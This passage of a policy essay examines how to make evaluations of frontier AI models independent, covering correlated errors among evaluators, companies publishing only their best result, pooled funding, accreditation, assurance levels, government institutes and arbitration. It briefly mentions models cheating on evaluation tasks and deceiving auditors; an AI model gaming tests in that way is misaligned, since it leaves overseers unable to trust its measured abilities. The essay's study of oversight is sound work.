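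The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence of the four cases, because the researchers compared randomly chosen groups and measured the pollution themselves. It is also a warning for Illinois, where AI developers will choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. But the reform would be harder in AI. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, while only a few organizations can evaluate frontier models. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a few days later, but a second AI evaluator would need access to the same version of the model. Much of the evaluator's work also involves judgment rather than measurement. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client, as they probably would with AI companies.

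Better audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so factories only moderately above the limit had much less to fear from an honest report. Honest AI audits may also change little if their findings carry no serious legal consequences.

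## Ways to avoid depending on one evaluator

Gujarat's reform combined random assignment, payment from a central pool and repeat checks by a second team. People have proposed all three for AI, along with several other ways to avoid relying on METR or any other single evaluator. Most would add a second evaluation, which is much less useful if it repeats the mistakes of the first.

### When a second evaluator adds information

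Suppose four organizations measure the same ability and someone averages their results. If their errors are unrelated, some results will be too high and others too low, and the average will typically be off by half as much as a single result. If the same cause pushes all four too high, averaging doesn't help. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which n evaluators have errors of the same typical size and every pair's errors have the same correlation, r:

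effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation r is 0 when the evaluators' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each evaluator's error has variance V, the average of n evaluators has an error with variance V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of m independent evaluators has an error with variance V / m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent evaluators, m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.6, four evaluators count as 4 / 2.8, or about 1.4, and their average typically has an error only 16% smaller than a single evaluator's.

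| Correlation of errors | 2 evaluators | 4 evaluators | 10 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation among four evaluators is 0.6, lowering it to 0.2 does more good than adding any number of evaluators while it stays at 0.6. A donor with money for one more evaluator should therefore look for one that works differently from the rest.

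Nobody seems to have measured r for the organizations that test frontier models, so 0.6 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured it for AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and five of them would have been worth 90% as much. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which still made them equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones. Organizations, unlike these models, can investigate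 a strange result, but the models' errors overlapped even though different companies had built them.

Different evaluators can make some of the same errors for several reasons. If METR overestimates how long a task takes people, anyone who reuses the task inherits the mistake. Evaluators with the same funder may neglect the same questions. If a company gives every tester the same early version of a model for the same few days, they may all underestimate the model. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and AI company employees share so many contacts and ideas about risk that they could form an ideological "monoculture".

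The same reasoning applies to searches for security flaws, where one genuine discovery is enough. If two teams each have a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, and their chances are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will find it. If they use the same methods and always find the same flaws, the chance stays at 50%.

### When a company can choose its result

Adding evaluators can make the published figure less accurate if the company chooses which result to publish. Suppose four equally good evaluators with independent errors test a model, and the company publishes only the best result. As Arbuzov explains, the published result will on average be too high by the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of four draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum is about 1.03, so the company's published score rises by about one standard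 deviation without any improvement in its model.

A company that gets results from four independent evaluators and publishes only the highest will tend to overstate its model's score, even if every evaluator is honest and competent. For example, if the model's true score is 60% and each result has a standard error of three points, the highest of the four will average about 63%. If the company published all four results, their average would have a standard error of only 1.5 points and would be as likely to be too low as too high.

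Choosing among results helps the company less when the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the average gain falls to about 0.65 standard deviations, because the company can exploit only the differences between results. Independent evaluators are therefore most useful when all of them publish, but they also give the company the most to gain from choosing which results are published.

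One easy remedy is to record each evaluation before it starts. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan that names the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need, and to justify any later change. If those plans were public, readers could see when a company had commissioned four evaluations but published only one. Companies could keep a plan confidential until launch, which would address their likely objection that a public list of tests could reveal unreleased products.

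### Repeating and opening up the work

The most direct way to check a measurement is for another team to repeat part of it, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. A second AI evaluator could rerun a random fifth of METR's tasks on the same version of a model, using its own harness and deciding for itself which runs involved cheating.

Having a second team rerun METR's tasks would catch problems in the setup and scoring, such as the effects METR found when it changed its testing software. But rerunning the tasks can't show that METR misjudged how long they take people. To check that, the second team would have to time people again or write its own tasks.

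Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing AI auditors could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. They also want someone to track how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Rerunning existing tasks is fairly cheap, because nobody has to write them or pay specialists to complete them again. But the company would have to give another organization access to its model, and METR would have to share its private tasks. Either might refuse because sharing increases the risk of a leak.

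Publishing data and code costs even less, and outsiders have already used them to test METR's statistics. Outsiders can find mistakes in the analysis this way, but not faults in tasks that only the evaluator can see. Publishing the tasks would expose those faults but spoil the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that in biosecurity, even the questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish. They suggest planting recognizable data in private tests so that evaluators can later check whether a model was trained on them. METR could also publish individual people's completion times without the tasks, which would let outsiders estimate one of the largest sources of error.

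Several evaluators could also work inside the same company and explain where their conclusions differ, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 proposed. OpenAI's four assessors are a start, but they are mostly studying different questions, so readers will get wider coverage but usually only one opinion on each question. To show whether another competent team would have reached the same verdict, two of them would have to study the same question and write down their conclusions before comparing notes. METR and Apollo Research could try this at OpenAI, since both are examining records from training. It would take more of OpenAI's staff time and use two scarce teams where one might be enough, so both the company and the evaluators have reasons to prefer dividing up the work.

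### Who assigns the evaluator and who pays

None of these checks stops a company from hiring the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Competition among evaluators alone doesn't solve that problem, and may have made it worse among credit rating agencies. Assigning evaluators at random solves it, but requires a pool of qualified evaluators. If only two organizations can test a model for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, only the other can be assigned.

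Kalkar and colleagues propose a committee that would choose an IVO based on its expertise, security and conflicts of interest. If several qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition judged on more than price. A company could object that its assigned evaluator had a conflict or lacked a skill, but could not choose a replacement. This approach is more practical than a lottery while the field is so small. It also gives the committee a lot of power, so its members would serve fixed terms and withdraw from decisions in which they had an interest.

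Under the proposal, a law would make AI companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their models needed. An administrator independent of both the companies and the evaluators would collect the money and pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A public body would approve the fees and budget. This has precedents in the United States, where drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors.

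Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for replication, retesting and responding to incidents. The administrator would release it when documented risks or evidence met set conditions, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve is probably the proposal's most useful feature, because few people now have a reason to pay for a second measurement when the first looks plausible. The administrator could also spend some of it on having a second team repeat randomly chosen evaluations, so that nobody could predict which ones would be repeated.

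In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them so none worked with the same company for too long. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a fairly deep audit would cost $1 million or more, so $50 million could pay for up to about 50 audits. Such a fund would run short of evaluators long before it ran short of money.

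Companies can also stop paying into a voluntary fund after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

A compulsory fund would remove that threat but create another dependence. Every evaluator would have the same funder, and if the administrator overlooked a risk, it might pay nobody to look for it. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside grants for new evaluators and methods, which would help, but evaluators would still need some donors outside the fund. Companies would lose money and their choice of evaluator, so they have strong reasons to oppose the fund, and the White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation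 organizations, which could gain from guaranteed funding. They acknowledge that many of the institutions their proposal needs do not exist yet.

### Accreditation and assurance levels

Accreditation is supposed to separate competent evaluators from firms that merely advertise the service. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate with endorsements for specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, would set standards that the government approved, inspect auditors' work and revoke the credentials of those who did poor work. Several governments could appoint its board, which would make it harder for one government to control.

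Kalkar and colleagues would license each IVO only for the kinds of work it has shown it can do. They also want to test evaluators on cases with known answers, some of them hidden among ordinary assignments, as forensic laboratories do. If several evaluators took the same tests, researchers could also estimate the correlation between their errors.

But accreditation could increase that correlation if evaluators all learned the same methods from the same courses. In one of Arbuzov's examples, twelve evaluators with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging still removes most of their random noise, so their verdict looks much more certain than it is. Accreditation could also protect established firms from competition, as official recognition did for the large credit rating agencies. Small evaluators would have good reason to resist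 expensive requirements, although Brundage and colleagues would let uncertified specialists do limited parts of an audit.

A certificate tells readers who did an audit but little about how deeply they looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 |
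| 2, moderate | Months | Selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At level 3, they have access to every model and can investigate any part of the company. At level 4, they assume that the company might be trying to deceive them, and add unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records of computing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the most advanced.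 They thought level 3 was at least very difficult at the time and level 4 was infeasible.

These labels would prevent the common mistake of treating every statement that "we found no evidence of danger" as equivalent, whether it follows three weeks of ordinary tests or three years of unrestricted access. They would do less to reduce dependence on one evaluator, since a single organization can do a level 1 audit and only level 4 requires several teams with no shared dependencies. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Transluce, which might do the audits. Companies may welcome a level 1 label, but they will probably be less willing to give the full access that level 3 requires.

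### Government testing and the joint exercises

A government institute is one of the few evaluators that doesn't need donations or fees. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares tests that governments develop themselves with those from contractors, grant recipients and AI companies. Government institutes offer security, independence from the companies and access to classified information. They are also expensive, and when they do all the work themselves, they do little to help other evaluators develop. Private organizations struggle to build tests from classified material and can't build them from the most sensitive material. But much biological testing doesn't require classified material. For example, anyone with the right expertise can test how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

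A government institute has public funding and access to classified information, so it is less likely to make the same errors as METR. But the institutes and METR are not fully independent, because the UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR and develops the software METR uses to run its tests. An institute's findings could also reflect its government's interests, and cooperation among several countries seems like a natural safeguard against this.

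The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each of the network's ten members did in these tests. They distinguish design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computers, data, money and model access a test needs), and an institute can have one without the other.

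| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore; United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan; South Korea; United States | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, and Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud and phishing. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Kenya's work broadened the exercise by adding risks that others might have missed, but it did not provide a second measurement, since a fault in Singapore's platform would have affected the Kenyan tasks too. Australia's independent runs in both later exercises were a better check on the measurements.

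In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which AI model did the scoring. The scorers generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could read the Kiswahili answers but had no control over the scorer. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused these errors.

National wealth can't fully explain who ran the models, since Canada's role was much like Kenya's. Secrecy can't explain it either in the multilingual tests of February 2025, which used two open-weight models that other institutes could have downloaded. Some members may have agreed to specialize, and the published reports may omit some of what they did. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. That would require more computing and coordination,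 and the lead institutes would have to accept less uniform results.

They also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found at most partial independence among teams that designed their tests but did not control the infrastructure. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The distinction between designing a test and controlling the infrastructure is still useful for thinking about METR, which designs its own tasks but depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models.

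### Arbitration and expert panels

When evaluators and companies disagree about access, the company currently decides. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority decide instead. If a company refused to provide some information, it would have to offer an alternative, and the authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough. Its decision would be final and legally binding. Companies are likely to resist this more than anything else in the proposal, because an outsider could order them to show an evaluator their trade secrets.

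Disputes about the findings would go to a separate panel of licensed evaluators who had taken no part in the original work. They would be paid from the fund's reserve to review the evidence or do more tests. The idea comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require a regulated firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. Any dispute that remained unresolved would be noted in the record.

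A panel of this kind could settle whether an evaluator ran a test properly, but it would struggle with risks that have no accepted test. Its members would also come from the same small community as the original evaluator. If the correlation between their errors were 0.6, even a unanimous panel of four would count as only about 1.4 independent opinions. The panel should therefore record each member's view before they discuss the case.

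Arbitration also takes time. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to a figure cited by Kalkar and colleagues, so a panel that took three months could rule on a model the company had already replaced. The rules would need a fallback clause for the period before a decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for refused access, in which auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Financial auditors already do something similar. This approach needs no new institution, but it works only if somebody acts on the auditor's conclusion.

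### The case for having few evaluators

One good reason to concentrate some of this work is that results from a single source are easier to compare. METR's time-horizon trend is useful because METR has applied much the same method to models going back to 2019. When it changed its tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates shifted even for the same models. Rival evaluators using different tasks would routinely produce such differences, and companies would quote whichever estimate suited them.

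Expertise is also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. Dividing them among more organizations might leave each team too small to build hard tests. Tests are expensive too, and a second, independent set of very long tasks could cost as much as the first.

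Kohli's experiment gives another reason for caution about panels. The nine AI judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on one set of questions, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The weaker judges made many of the same mistakes, so they sometimes outvoted the best one when it was right. However, Kohli could identify the best judge only by comparing the judges' answers with those of 100 people. Nobody has a similar answer key for catastrophic risk, so a government that wanted to rely on the best evaluator would have trouble identifying it.

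Security is a reason to use only a few evaluators, up to a point, because fewer organizations then hold secrets that could leak. But an evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them, so one break-in could do more damage. Brundage and colleagues also mention the worry that a shared auditor could pass information from one company to another.

These arguments are strongest for building expensive tests, and weaker for running them and interpreting the results. Developers, governments and evaluators could share the cost of one large set of long tasks. A second team, with a different funder, could rerun a sample of them and write a few of its own. Its own tasks would be too few to produce a precise time horizon, but they could show whether a model that did well on the shared set also did well on work the first evaluator had not chosen.
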